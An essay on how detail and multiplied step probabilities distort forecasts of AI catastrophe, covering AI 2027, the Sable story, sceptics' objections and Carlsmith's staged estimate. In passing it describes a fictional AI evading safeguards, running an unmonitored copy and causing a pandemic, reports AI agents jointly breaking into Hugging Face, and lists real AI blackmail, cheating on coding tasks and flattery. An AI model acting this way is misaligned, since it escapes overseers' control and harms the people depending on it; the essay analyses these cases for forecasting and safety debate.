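These predictions are tentative because the original experiments mostly added one detail to one sentence, while this passage contains dozens. Readers of a long story may forget most of the details and judge it by a general impression.

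### What happened to real readers

A story can lead readers to act without changing how likely they think a catastrophe is. Lifland said the *AI 2027* authors hoped a scenario would feel "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. Someone might give AI catastrophe a 5% chance before and after reading it, but decide to write to a politician only afterwards. If a 5% risk already justified writing, the story corrected a failure to act without misleading the reader. Even Marcus mostly approved of the attempt to get people to act, though he feared it would speed up the race to build AI by making the technology look imminent.

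The reader's estimate might also rise to 10%, but that alone would not prove an error, because the story may have revealed a route they had overlooked. An experiment could distinguish error from learning. Two groups would read the ending in which AI kills almost everyone. One group would then estimate the probability that AI will do so by the end of 2030 by any route, and the other would estimate the probability that it will do so by that date by roughly the route in the story. Both groups would have read the same story, so new information in it could not justify a higher average estimate for the route than for the outcome. A third group that estimated the outcome without reading the story would show how much the story had changed people's estimates, but not whether the change was justified.

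None of the experiments described so far were about AI catastrophe, and Marcus cites none that were. The available evidence about readers of *AI 2027* comes mainly from what journalists, critics and its authors wrote or said afterwards.

Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. Lifland's impression is that many of them came to take the possibility of rapid progress more seriously. He regards this as a change in the right direction, but whether it was depends on whether the authors are right about AI.

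The clearest misunderstanding was about the date. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a later post by the project, criticizes articles in the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror for implying that the authors had been confident of reaching a major AI milestone in 2027, when that was only the year they considered most likely. Lifland thought the title *AI 2027* had contributed to the heavy focus on timing, and the authors added a clarification to the top of the story in November 2025.

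Here readers mistook a detail for the claim, as the commenter on *Burdensome Details* had feared. But the journalists misreported how confident the authors were, which is different from overestimating the probability themselves. A journalist could make this mistake while thinking the whole forecast absurd. The title could also have caused the mistake, even without the plot.

Other readers found the story gripping but still thought it improbable. *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026), a review by the sceptics' group The NESS, called the basic elements "individually plausible" but the whole scenario unlikely. These judgments are consistent. The reviewer also thought something similar might happen eventually, and that adding 20 years to the timetable would not be very comforting.

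The same reviewer misremembers part of the plot, writing that China steals core technology from Agent-1, when in the story it steals the weights of Agent-2. The error doesn't affect the reviewer's argument, which suggests that at least one attentive reader remembered the general course of events but not the exact scenario. Someone who remembers a story this way is judging the likelihood of a range of similar scenarios.

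Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, bet the authors that *AI 2027* would prove less accurate than a forecast Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kulveit would win $100 if he was right and pay $800 if he was wrong. The bet makes financial sense only for someone who gives *AI 2027* less than a one-in-nine chance of being at least as accurate as the earlier forecast.

These examples show that detail does not mislead every reader. But people who publish reviews or offer bets have usually thought about a forecast more carefully than most of its audience. Their reactions are weak evidence of how the story affects someone who read it once, or heard about it from a friend, and never tried to estimate its probability.

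Detail may also have helped the careful readers disagree more precisely. Harms went through the story almost month by month, rejecting some steps and accepting others. The authors had encouraged this by offering $100 for each error anyone found and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. Lifland was disappointed that few people wrote alternatives he found exciting. Most readers therefore had no equally vivid alternative to compare the story with.

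### Stories in which AI goes well

Detailed stories can also make people feel too safe. In an example from Yudkowsky's 2006 draft, someone says not to worry about nanotechnological war, because a UN commission will develop the technology first, stop it from spreading until a defence exists, and keep that defence effective against every accident and attack from then on. But every one of these steps has to succeed, and the failure of any one could be fatal.

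The happier ending of *AI 2027* also depends on several things happening. The company has to slow down, its new methods have to work within a few months, and its lead over China has to last long enough. Lifland said the authors tried for some time to write a good ending with much more time to make AI safe, but could not find one that seemed realistic. Harms thought the published ending contained "wildly optimistic miracles". A reader who finds this ending convincing because each step follows from the last may be making the same mistake as one who finds the extinction ending too convincing.

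Refuting a hopeful story does not make a good outcome much less likely either, if there are many other ways for things to go well. One reader, Yitzi, wrote an alternative to *AI 2027* in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest together delay the most powerful AI into the next decade. If each has an independent 30% chance, as in the authors' example, the chance that all three happen is 2.7%, but the chance that at least one happens and gives people some extra time is about 66%.

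## Why do requests for a concrete mechanism produce stories that look implausible?

People who warn that AI could kill everyone often write detailed stories because sceptics say the warning is too vague to assess and ask for a mechanism. These stories have to include details that nobody could know. Sceptics then pick out a detail that seems absurd and conclude that the danger is absurd too.

Answering a request for a concrete mechanism means adding details, and each added detail makes an objection more likely. Suppose a reader has a 10% chance of finding any given detail ridiculous, independently of the others. The reader then has a 27% chance of finding something ridiculous in a story with three details, and an 88% chance in a story with 20. A writer who cuts the story back to three details will probably hear again that it is too vague. It is reasonable to ask for more than a bare assertion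 and to object to an absurd detail, but an absurd detail doesn't show that the outcome is unlikely, because other paths to the same outcome may not include it.

Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objected both to its abstractness and to the concrete story it tells. A reader who had hoped for a clear account of how AI systems could endanger humanity wrote in *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the book was vague and its argument "completely abstract". Yet the book also contains a long story about a fictional AI called Sable. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* called the argument "not well developed" and also mocked the choice of AI researchers as the story's first victims.

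The two complaints are compatible, since an argument can be too thin and its illustration too fanciful. But trying to answer one often makes the other worse.

### When a mechanism makes the danger seem less likely

Naming a cause usually makes an event seem more likely, but Tversky and Kahneman's experiments also suggest when it will make the event seem less likely. They found that adding a motive makes an act seem more likely if the motive explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself and would not have occurred to the reader. Stories about very advanced AI often describe methods that explain the catastrophe and surprise the reader, but few readers think those methods are likely.

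Many of these methods are unfamiliar because the writer is trying to imagine what something cleverer than people would do. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky said he did not expect "marching robot armies with glowing red eyes", because a smart AI would not choose a fight that people had a chance of winning. His reasoning is sensible, but it rules out the kind of AI attack that most people know from films. The alternatives are harder to imagine, and Sherman and colleagues found that trying to imagine an event can make it seem less likely if it is hard to imagine.

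An unusual method can also keep people from considering more typical ones. People thought Sarah was less likely to hate some type of pet when the question mentioned horses, apparently because they stopped thinking of tarantulas. Similarly, someone who vaguely fears cyberattacks and engineered diseases might worry less after reading about microscopic factories, even though the story gives no reason to think those dangers are less likely. A complicated method might have the same effect simply because it takes effort to follow, as Redden and Frederick found with long lists.

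These are guesses based on experiments about pets, diseases and dice. If they are right, an honest answer to a request for a mechanism can lower a reader's estimate of how likely the outcome is for bad reasons. A reader could also have a good reason to lower it, because if the people who have thought hardest about the danger can't describe a workable path, perhaps there isn't one.

### The Sable story

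*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarizes a three-chapter story about Sable, the newest model of a fictional company called Galvanic. Sable gets past its makers' safeguards and secretly runs an unmonitored copy of itself. It causes a pandemic, improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence, invents microscopic factories, and eventually covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels.

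Yudkowsky and Soares do not present their story as a forecast. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page on the book's website, they write that every detail is "an opportunity for that story to be wrong". They set the start of the story as early as possible because the near future is easier to write about, and they are unsure whether anything like it will happen soon. They write that it could also have begun with AI progress stalling for years until somebody finds a better algorithm, or with AI spreading gradually through the economy and mostly behaving well until it is able to push people aside.

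Another page, *Resources for Part II*, applies the conjunction rule to their own story. They write that each choice may seem plausible, but after only a few choices the particular path has a very low probability. They think the outcome is "more predictable than the pathway" because many paths lead to it.

That would make mockery of individual details mostly irrelevant, but it also means the story can't do much to support the book's conclusion, because one path to extinction does not show that nearly all paths end there. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that ten or a hundred stories might be more convincing. A hundred stories could show that many paths are feasible, but writers who expect extinction will give most of their stories that ending whether or not they are right. The support for "nearly all" has to come from arguments about how AIs acquire goals and how much power they could gain. Yudkowsky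 and Soares agree that these arguments, in the first part of the book, "ultimately carry the case".

They also claim that their story is "more plausible, and thus less realistic" than the real future will be. They expect that future to be full of strange details that would confuse readers, just as social media and widespread obesity would have baffled most people in 1925. Adding any particular strange event would make the story less probable, as would adding one of the shocks that *AI 2027* left out, but the strange event would also make the story harder to believe.

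In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents jointly broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for the evaluation group METR, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought readers would have dismissed the same events in a story as "too on the nose" (quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*). Most far-fetched stories never come true, though, and nobody keeps count of them. A story's strangeness is therefore some evidence against it, but weaker evidence than it feels.

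Kraus objected more to how people behave in the story than to Sable's abilities. In the story, Galvanic does no real safety testing, there are no meaningful AI regulations, and intelligence agencies blame human hackers for Sable's cyberattacks. Nobody suspects an AI even during a plague that lasts for years. Kraus called these assumptions "seriously implausible" in a world with such advanced AI, and argued that the book sometimes assumes society will "sleepwalk" into superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

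The objection that people would notice the danger and respond effectively is better than ridicule of a single method, because it bears on the probability of the outcome. An effective response would block many paths at once, including ones with no pandemic or microscopic factories. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity is not good at responding to shocks, a claim Kraus thought would take a book of its own to assess.

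### A version closer to current AI

80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* accompanies a video by AI in Context that retells the Sable story. The team listed its changes in a document that compares the two versions. The team simplified the plot because it had 40 minutes for both the story and the book's main arguments. It also made Sable more like a larger version of current language models.

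| Sable in the book | Sable in the video | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Has a long-term memory similar to a person's | Leaves this out | Simplicity |
| Reasons mostly in long strings of numbers | Reasons in tokens, the pieces of text that current models produce | Simplicity and similarity to current AI |
| Thinks as one mind across 200,000 processors | Runs as many separate copies | Simplicity and similarity to current AI |
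| Influences its later training indirectly | Retrains itself | Simplicity and similarity to current AI |

Changes like these do not always make a story less probable. Removing a detail makes the story more probable, or leaves its probability unchanged, because it then contains fewer claims. If the video doesn't mention long-term memory, it covers futures in which AIs have it as well as those in which they don't.

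Replacing one detail of a story with another can raise or lower the story's probability. Suppose a writer thinks there is a 60% chance that the first dangerous AI will reason in numbers and a 40% chance that it will reason in words. Choosing words because viewers are used to chatbots makes the story a third less probable, even if it becomes easier to believe. If the writer instead thinks words are more likely, choosing them makes the story more probable. AI in Context did not say which kind of AI it considered more likely. It said that the book's choices were also realistic, and that its own version shows that danger may not require a major breakthrough in how AIs work.

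If that is right, the video describes a second feasible path, and the two versions together give more reason for concern than either alone. But the change also creates a new plot problem. In the book, Sable's thoughts drift into something like a new language, and an alarm that should have gone off stays silent. People can read an AI's reasoning more easily when it is in ordinary words, so a critic of the video can ask why nobody at Galvanic read Sable's.

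### The sceptics' case

Barnett and colleagues object that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts only what future superintelligent AIs will do, and no story could answer that objection. They accept that Yudkowsky and Soares can't be expected to produce an existing hostile superintelligence as evidence, but they want the theory behind the warning to make testable predictions about earlier AIs.

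Barnett and colleagues argue that the available evidence suggests AIs are not plotting to kill everybody. Millions of people use them every day, in situations unlike those in training, and rarely if ever catch one doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI's friendly behaviour reveals little about its real motives, since its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

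The book's website lists misbehaviour by real AIs, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks, flattery and antisemitic outbursts, as signs of "alien" drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that people do all these things, so the list fits human-like drives better. They also reject the book's comparison between AI training and evolution, because evolution can shape a brain only through genes, while training directly adjusts every connection in an AI's network. They therefore expect developers to have much closer control over the drives an AI learns.

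Finally, they doubt that a sharp line will separate AIs too weak to do harm from AIs too strong to stop. They compare the stages in between to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not take over the world. If AIs pass through such stages, developers can find and fix problems. Like Kraus's objection about society, this would make many paths to catastrophe less likely at once.

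In a line-by-line response to the essay, a reader, S.K., argued that no existing AI could survive without people, so even a hostile one would gain nothing by attacking them. A commenter on a repost of the essay by Barnett and colleagues argued that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, and that a logical argument for those dangers can be sound before anyone has observed them.

These replies explain why nobody has seen an attempted takeover, but the theory should still yield smaller predictions, and it can. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that training AIs to complete tasks gives them goals based on success, and calls the break-in a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing such goals in unintended ways. People can test that idea on existing systems. It supports the claim that training can produce goals nobody wanted, which is one part of the case for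 catastrophe, but it doesn't show that such goals would lead an AI to kill everyone.

Barnett and colleagues suspect Yudkowsky and Soares of fitting their theory to whatever happens. But it can be legitimate to treat bad behaviour as strong evidence and good behaviour as weak evidence. Suppose an AI with dangerous goals would misbehave visibly in 5% of tests, and a safe one in 1%. One case of misbehaviour multiplies the odds that the AI is dangerous by five, while one clean test lowers them by only about 4%. A hundred clean tests would still cut the odds by about 98% if they were independent. Conversations with the same model are far from independent, and a dangerous AI might behave well whenever it suspects a test, so the real reduction would be smaller.

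Sceptics can also argue that if so many paths lead to extinction, it should be easy to describe one that stands up to scrutiny. This is a fair objection if the path only has to be feasible, since a single workable path would answer it. But it is a poor objection if the path has to be likely, because each path in a large set can be very unlikely.

There may also be reasons why nobody publishes a workable path. It might depend on inventions that nobody has made yet, and anyone who knew a practical way to kill large numbers of people should keep it secret. These explanations can be true, but someone who was wrong could give them just as easily.

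### Predicting defeat without predicting the moves

Yudkowsky answers requests for a concrete mechanism with a comparison to chess. He said in the talk that he could predict that someone would lose to Stockfish, a leading chess program, but not how. If he could foresee all of Stockfish's moves, he could play equally well himself.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains where this confidence comes from. Suppose you are playing against Deep Blue, the chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, and you give each of its possible next moves a probability. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. Your predictions for each move are the same for both programs, but you expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. You suspect that a surprising move from Deep Blue means it has seen something you missed, whereas a surprising move from RandomBlue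 makes you expect to beat it sooner.

The prediction therefore depends on knowing that Deep Blue chooses moves in order to win, and that it is good at doing so. Its programmers knew the first because they built it that way. Evidence for the second comes from results. As Stafford explains in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, chess ratings, called Elo ratings, depend on players' wins and losses against each other. The highest rating any human has reached is 2882, and the best programs are above 3600. The standard formula turns a difference in ratings into an expected score:

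expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

A human rated 2882 playing a program rated 3600 has an expected score of about 0.016 per game, or 1.6 points from 100 games, counting a draw as half a point. This is only a rough guide, because programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs. Someone who knew nothing about chess could make this prediction from the ratings alone.

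There is no such record for conflicts between humanity and a more intelligent AI. Programs have beaten people at many separate tasks, but we can't tell from this how those skills would combine in a struggle for control of the world. The two sides would also start with unequal resources. Chess players normally begin with the same pieces, and a weaker player can win if the stronger one gives up enough of them. Humans would begin with nearly all the factories, weapons and power stations, although an AI that people already relied on to run these would have a much better start.

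The real world also has fewer fixed rules than chess, which could help either side. A cleverer opponent might find options people had not thought of, as Yudkowsky expects. But greater intelligence doesn't win every game. Nobody can beat a careful player at noughts and crosses, and Arbital accepts that its argument may fail in very simple, closed settings.

Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* that the world is too chaotic for very long and elaborate plans to succeed. They think that extra intelligence stops improving predictions beyond some point. They expect AI to outdo people mainly at work whose results others can check, such as software and engineering. They also note that people in a contest with AI would have AI tools of their own.

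They cite Swedish army tests in which the heads of large companies scored lower on average than doctors, though the executives earned about three times as much. This suggests that leadership depends on more than intelligence. But the comparison is between people with fairly similar abilities, so it is weak evidence about an AI far more capable than any of them. They wrote when GPT-3 was a leading language model, and AI has improved enormously since. But much of the progress has been in work whose results can be checked, such as programming, where they expected AI to excel, so it does not settle whether AI would be as good at long-term strategy against opponents.

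The comparison also assumes that the two sides are opponents. Stockfish tries to beat its opponent because its programmers designed it to, whereas people disagree about whether a powerful AI would oppose humanity at all. Someone could be certain that humans would lose such a conflict and still not know whether one will happen. The chess argument is a good reason not to demand the exact method of attack, but anyone who uses it still needs to explain why an AI would have hostile aims and why its advantage would be large enough.

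### When a missing mechanism is evidence

A failure to supply a mechanism counts against a claim only if the person making it would be more likely to have one if the claim were true. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the effect:

odds after = odds before × P(no mechanism if the claim is true) / P(no mechanism if the claim is false)

Here, "mechanism" means a mechanism that stands up to expert scrutiny. A false claim can still have one, because experts can miss mistakes or because something else may prevent the outcome even when the mechanism is sound. The table uses invented figures and starts from a claim with a 10% probability.

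| Type of claim | Chance of having a mechanism if the claim is true | Chance of having one if it is false | Probability if no mechanism appears | Probability if one appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar danger, such as a bridge about to collapse | 95% | 20% | 0.7% | 35% |
| A danger that experts partly understand | 50% | 20% | 6.5% | 22% |
| A danger that depends on unknown inventions | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |

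An engineer who says that a bridge will collapse but can't point to a weak part is probably wrong. In the last row, the missing mechanism makes no difference. This answers one objection to the claim but doesn't support it, so the 10% has to come from other arguments. Otherwise anyone could defend any prophecy by saying that the cause is beyond human understanding.

The last two columns also show that if a missing mechanism would lower a sceptic's estimate, a good one has to raise it. The size of the increase depends on how easily people can produce convincing mechanisms for false claims. A skilled storyteller can often do this, so a well-told story is weaker evidence than a plain explanation that engineers have tried and failed to fault.

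Some parts of a warning about AI can be explained in more detail than others. Nobody can be expected to describe in detail a weapon that a superintelligence might invent, just as nobody in 1925 could have explained how a computer virus spreads. But AI companies are already training AIs, studying their behaviour and writing rules for their use. If training tends to produce dangerous goals, researchers should be able to explain how and find early signs of it. They should be able to do the same for the ways developers might fail to notice or stop a dangerous AI. If years of research produced no such explanations or signs, that would count heavily against the warning.

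Optimists are also asked for concrete mechanisms. Yudkowsky said in the talk that there was no "real engineering plan for us surviving" that he could criticise, and the book's website invites doubters to write their own detailed story of the future. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the stories that end well to depend on AIs that are unrealistically easy to control or unrealistically weak. The lack of a plan is strong evidence of danger if safety requires a complete design before anyone builds a superintelligence. It is weaker evidence if people can make AI safe by fixing problems as they appear, as Barnett and colleagues expect, because even a successful process would then start without a complete plan.

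A fair request to somebody who warns of catastrophe would therefore ask about the steps that many paths share, in as much detail as present knowledge allows:

- Why would an AI come to have goals that conflict with human survival?
- Why would its makers fail to notice, or fail to stop it?
- What would give it enough power to win, even against people with AI tools of their own?
- What should we expect to see in the next few years if this is right, and what would make you less worried?

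If the claimant says the attack itself could take many forms, the sceptic can ask for one feasible example in outline, without a date, a place or instructions for a weapon. The sceptic should also say beforehand which answers would raise their own estimate.

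## Does multiplying the probabilities of the steps correct the error?

A common remedy for a persuasive story is to list its steps, give each a probability and multiply. Marcus did this to the ending of *AI 2027* in which AI replaces humanity. He supposed that the ending needed eight unlikely things to happen, such as a cure for the unreliability of AI agents, a breakthrough in how AIs reason and some very specific political choices. He gave each a 5% chance, which he considered generous, and assumed for simplicity that they were independent:

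0.05⁸ ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻¹¹

That is about 4 in 100 billion. Marcus concluded that the story's final scene, in which tame human-like creatures have taken our place, has practically no chance of coming true within a decade.

Marcus is surely right that the exact story is unlikely, since it contains many details besides those eight. But we can learn little from the size of his number, because it depends almost entirely on probabilities he made up for the purpose. Eight steps at 50% each give 0.4%, and eight at 90% give 43%.

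The result is even weaker evidence about AI catastrophe in general, and Marcus did not claim that it ruled one out. But he blurred the difference between a step that happens late and one that never happens. He wrote that a late step would delay everything after it, and that the whole scenario fails if any step does not happen. If all eight steps happened five years late, AI would still replace humanity. His 5% might be a fair estimate of the chance that a step happens on schedule but a poor estimate of the chance that it ever happens.

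Independence is an especially bad assumption for this story. OpenBrain uses Agent-1 to help build Agent-2, which then helps build Agent-3. If an AI as good at research as Agent-2 existed, the next breakthrough would be much more likely than it seems today.

### Nate Silver's six stages

People can make almost any event look improbable by multiplying, including events that later happen. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, gave this error its name. (He had previously called it the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", a phrase that Loosemore had used as a title in 2006.)

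His main example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump had to survive: a free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates and an endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%.

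By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures for the other two implied a 25% chance of the nomination, but the odds on prediction markets, where people bet on events, implied about 75%. Trump went on to win the nomination.

A single win does not refute a 2% forecast, and Yudkowsky accepted that a low figure might have been reasonable in August. The 25% chance of passing the last two stages is harder to defend. A candidate who has survived scrutiny and the early votes is probably stronger than he had seemed, so his chances in the later stages should rise. If Silver had kept 50% for each of the first four stages and given Trump a 75% chance of passing the last two, the total would have been 4.7%, three times as high. With the same 75%, he could have kept his original total by giving each of the first four stages about 38%.

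The comparison is slightly unfair to Silver, because traders in the markets knew how Trump had passed the four stages, while Silver had to allow for every way of passing them, including narrowly. Even so, the gap between 25% and 75% is large.

### When the steps share a cause

Silver knew that the probability for each stage should be conditional on success in the earlier ones. The hard part is imagining that something surprising has already happened, and then changing one's other beliefs as much as one would if it really had.

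A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a catastrophe requires five steps, and that advanced AI is either hard to control or easy to control. There is a 30% chance that we live in the hard world, where each step has a probability of 0.9. In the easy world, each has a probability of 0.2. Someone who doesn't know which world they live in should give the first step a probability of 0.41:

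0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

If they use 0.41 for all five steps, they get 0.41⁵, or 1.2%. The correct method works out the probability of catastrophe in each world and then combines them:

0.3 × 0.9⁵ + 0.7 × 0.2⁵ = 0.177

The true probability is 17.7%, about 15 times as high. Each step that happens is evidence that we live in the hard world, which makes the next step more likely:

| Step | Chance of living in the hard world, given the earlier steps | Chance of this step, given the earlier steps |
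|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 41% |
| 2 | 66% | 66% |
| 3 | 90% | 83% |
| 4 | 98% | 88% |
| 5 | 99% | 90% |

The product of the last column, before rounding, is 17.7%. The chain formula therefore gives the right answer, but only if the person using it raises the later probabilities this steeply. Few people would think to give the fifth step 90% when the first looks less likely than not.

Multiplying can also give too high an answer if an early step makes later ones less likely. For example, a serious AI accident might frighten governments into strict regulation. Someone who ignored this reaction would overestimate the chance that a second, worse accident follows.

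### Optional steps and timid numbers

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability that all of them happen, but the outcome may not require all of them. Silver's final stage turned out to be optional, because Trump had won enough delegates before the convention to avoid a fight there. The product leaves out the chance that the outcome happens without at least one of the steps, and that chance may be large or tiny. A calculation that treats a pandemic as a necessary step in an AI takeover will miss many routes, because an AI could take over without causing one. Requiring that the AI gain a great deal of power excludes almost nothing, since it could hardly take over otherwise.

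Even when every step is necessary, people may choose probabilities that are too close to the middle of the range. Suppose an outcome has ten stages and someone gives each a probability of 80%. The product is 11%. If the true figure for each stage is 93.3%, the product is 50%. The person was 13 percentage points too low at each stage, but the final answer is less than a quarter of what it should be.

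People who have read about overconfidence may be especially prone to this mistake. Yudkowsky pointed out that the markets' figure for Trump implied something like a 90% chance of winning enough delegates and then an 80% chance of winning the convention. Both numbers would have sounded rash without the market prices as evidence. Someone who cautiously avoids high probabilities for each stage can therefore end up very confident that the whole scenario won't happen.

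A sceptic can also lower the overall probability by adding stages. Someone who splits a 50% stage into two equally likely parts should give each part about 71%, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. Giving each part 50% instead halves the overall probability without any new evidence.

Multiplying can also make a story look too likely. If the true probability of each of the ten stages is 0.8 and someone estimates 0.933 for each, they will get 50% when the answer is 11%. In the experiments with marbles, people overrated a chain of likely draws when they judged it as a whole. The multiple-stage fallacy arises when people judge each stage and multiply. A person could make both mistakes about the same story, depending on whether they are asked about the whole story or each stage.

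### The case for multiplying

The chain formula is a theorem, so the product must be right if every step is necessary and each probability is correctly estimated given the earlier steps. Arbital nevertheless quotes Yudkowsky as calling the method "doomed" and advising people never to use it. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that the name "multiple-stage fallacy" leaves it unclear whether the fallacy is using stages at all or making particular mistakes with them.

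Yudkowsky had also criticized the blogger Jeff Kaufman, who had estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work for him. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that his post had avoided most of the alleged faults. He had made each probability conditional on nothing having gone wrong earlier. For instance, he thought the cost of running a simulation of his brain was unlikely to be an obstacle, because a society that had got that far would probably have cheap and powerful computers.

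He also saw no important alternative to scanning and simulating the brain, and gave physical revival less than a 0.1% chance. He said he had wanted cryonics to work and was not looking for reasons to reject it. Before building the model, he had chosen a probability above which he would sign up.

Kaufman conceded that his first version contained so many "other" categories that unspecified problems had a combined 75% chance of ruining the plan, which he had to correct. He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine that several earlier steps have succeeded and take full account of that, and that this is "a reason to take predictions you make this way less seriously".

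A commenter on Yudkowsky's post illustrated how success at early steps might change the probabilities of later ones. Kaufman's figures gave about a 3% chance that his freezing and storage would go well. If they did, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become popular and well funded, which would also make most of the later obstacles smaller. To account for this properly, Kaufman would have had to reconsider about 30 probabilities in light of all the others.

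Despite these problems, Kaufman recommends the method because people have little basis for guessing directly about a large, uncertain matter. Listing the steps makes them think about each one and helps them avoid overoptimistic plans. Businesses use the same method to predict how many visitors to a website will become customers, and he says it works much better than guessing the total. That is a good argument for the method where people can count past cases. A business can check how many visitors passed each stage last month, but nobody has such figures for an AI catastrophe.

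A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, which ran forecasting tournaments, also recalled that its top forecasters multiplied stages "all the time". This is one person's memory, and it concerns questions that were resolved within a few years at most. Skill at such questions has not fully carried over to AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, the people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated 18 months of AI progress more than AI experts had. Their underestimates may have been unrelated to multiplying stages.

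### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, produced the best-known staged estimate of AI risk. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he estimated the probability that AI systems would seek power against their makers' wishes and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considered systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power over people would help them carry out those plans.

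Nate Soares, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, gave his own quick figures for the same six steps in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*:

| Step by 2070, given those above it | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
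| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six steps | 5% | 69% |

Carlsmith knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and listed the biases it involves. He called his 5% a lower limit because a catastrophe could happen without all six steps, and he would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. But he warned that an argument with very few premises can hide how many separate things have to be true. His estimate ranged from about 1% to 40% in sensitivity tests, and by May 2022 his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%.

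Soares suspected that the number of steps had largely determined Carlsmith's estimate of 5%. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%, and multiplying n such steps gives about 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six, and Carlsmith's estimate lies between the two.

Carlsmith had tried to guard against this by also writing a three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. It again gave about 5%, whereas if his estimates were simply being pulled towards 50%, using fewer steps should have raised the answer. However, he had deliberately made the two versions agree, so the match is weak evidence that he escaped the bias. Soares got 77% from the three-step version and 69% from the six-step one, and took the difference as a sign that he had not fully corrected for the fallacy.

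Carlsmith also restated his argument positively, as a list of ways in which the catastrophe might not happen, and got about 95% for avoiding it. Soares thought this did not help. Any one of those ways would be enough, so moderate probabilities for each now push the chance of survival up towards 63 in 64. He proposed testing the estimate with a list of things that humanity needs in order to survive:

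- at least 20 years to prepare (50%)
- a fairly easy technical problem (75%)
- a research culture that takes the problem seriously and is competent (60%)

Their product is 22.5%, which leaves a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Soares used these numbers, which he did not endorse, to show that an equally modest-looking list could produce a frightening answer.

Carlsmith replied that such a list depends on the claim that survival requires all three things, which is far from certain. Competent researchers might solve an easy problem in 15 years, for example. Suppose that humanity is sure to survive with all three and has an even chance otherwise. Survival then has a probability of 61%:

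0.225 + 0.775 × 0.5 = 0.61

Carlsmith answered more broadly that some arguments do need many things to be true. A prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them should have a separate probability for each part. The skill is in dividing an argument where the real uncertainties are. If Trump's talent as a campaigner drives his chances at every stage, for example, a forecaster should make that talent a premise. Carlsmith thought that even the shortest version of his own argument needed three claims: that the AI arrives, that making it safe is difficult, and that people fail to make it safe.

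He was also willing to look for causes that link the steps, such as rapid progress in AI or general incompetence in society. Thorstad (2026) identifies another in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He argues that the case for Carlsmith's third and fourth steps rests largely on the idea that AIs with many different goals would find power useful and therefore seek it. Both steps are more likely if that idea is sound and less likely if it fails, so anyone who accepts the third step because of it should also raise their probability for the fourth.

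Thorstad himself thinks the idea is inadequate. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI could likewise find power useful without seeking it at humanity's expense. He intends this argument to lower the probability of both steps, which is another reason not to treat them as independent.

The fourth step could make the fifth more or less likely. An AI that can do a trillion dollars of damage is more likely to be able to do worse, and Soares thought few systems would be capable of that much damage but no more. But the damage would also be a warning. Carlsmith expected that an attack that killed 50 million people would bring research bans and intense international cooperation. Soares agreed, but thought such an attack was unlikely. He expected people to waste lesser warnings, as he thought they had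 wasted COVID-19's warning about pandemics.

The multiple-stage fallacy cannot explain most of the gap between the two men, because Soares's estimate was about 17 times as high even in the three-step version, where they used the same steps. Their different forecasts of when the technology would arrive account for a factor of 1.3, their estimates of how hard it would be to make safe for 2.7, and their estimates of the chance that unsafe systems would disempower humanity for 4.8. Dividing the estimate into steps made these disagreements visible, but better multiplication would not settle them.

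### A staged estimate of 2.6%

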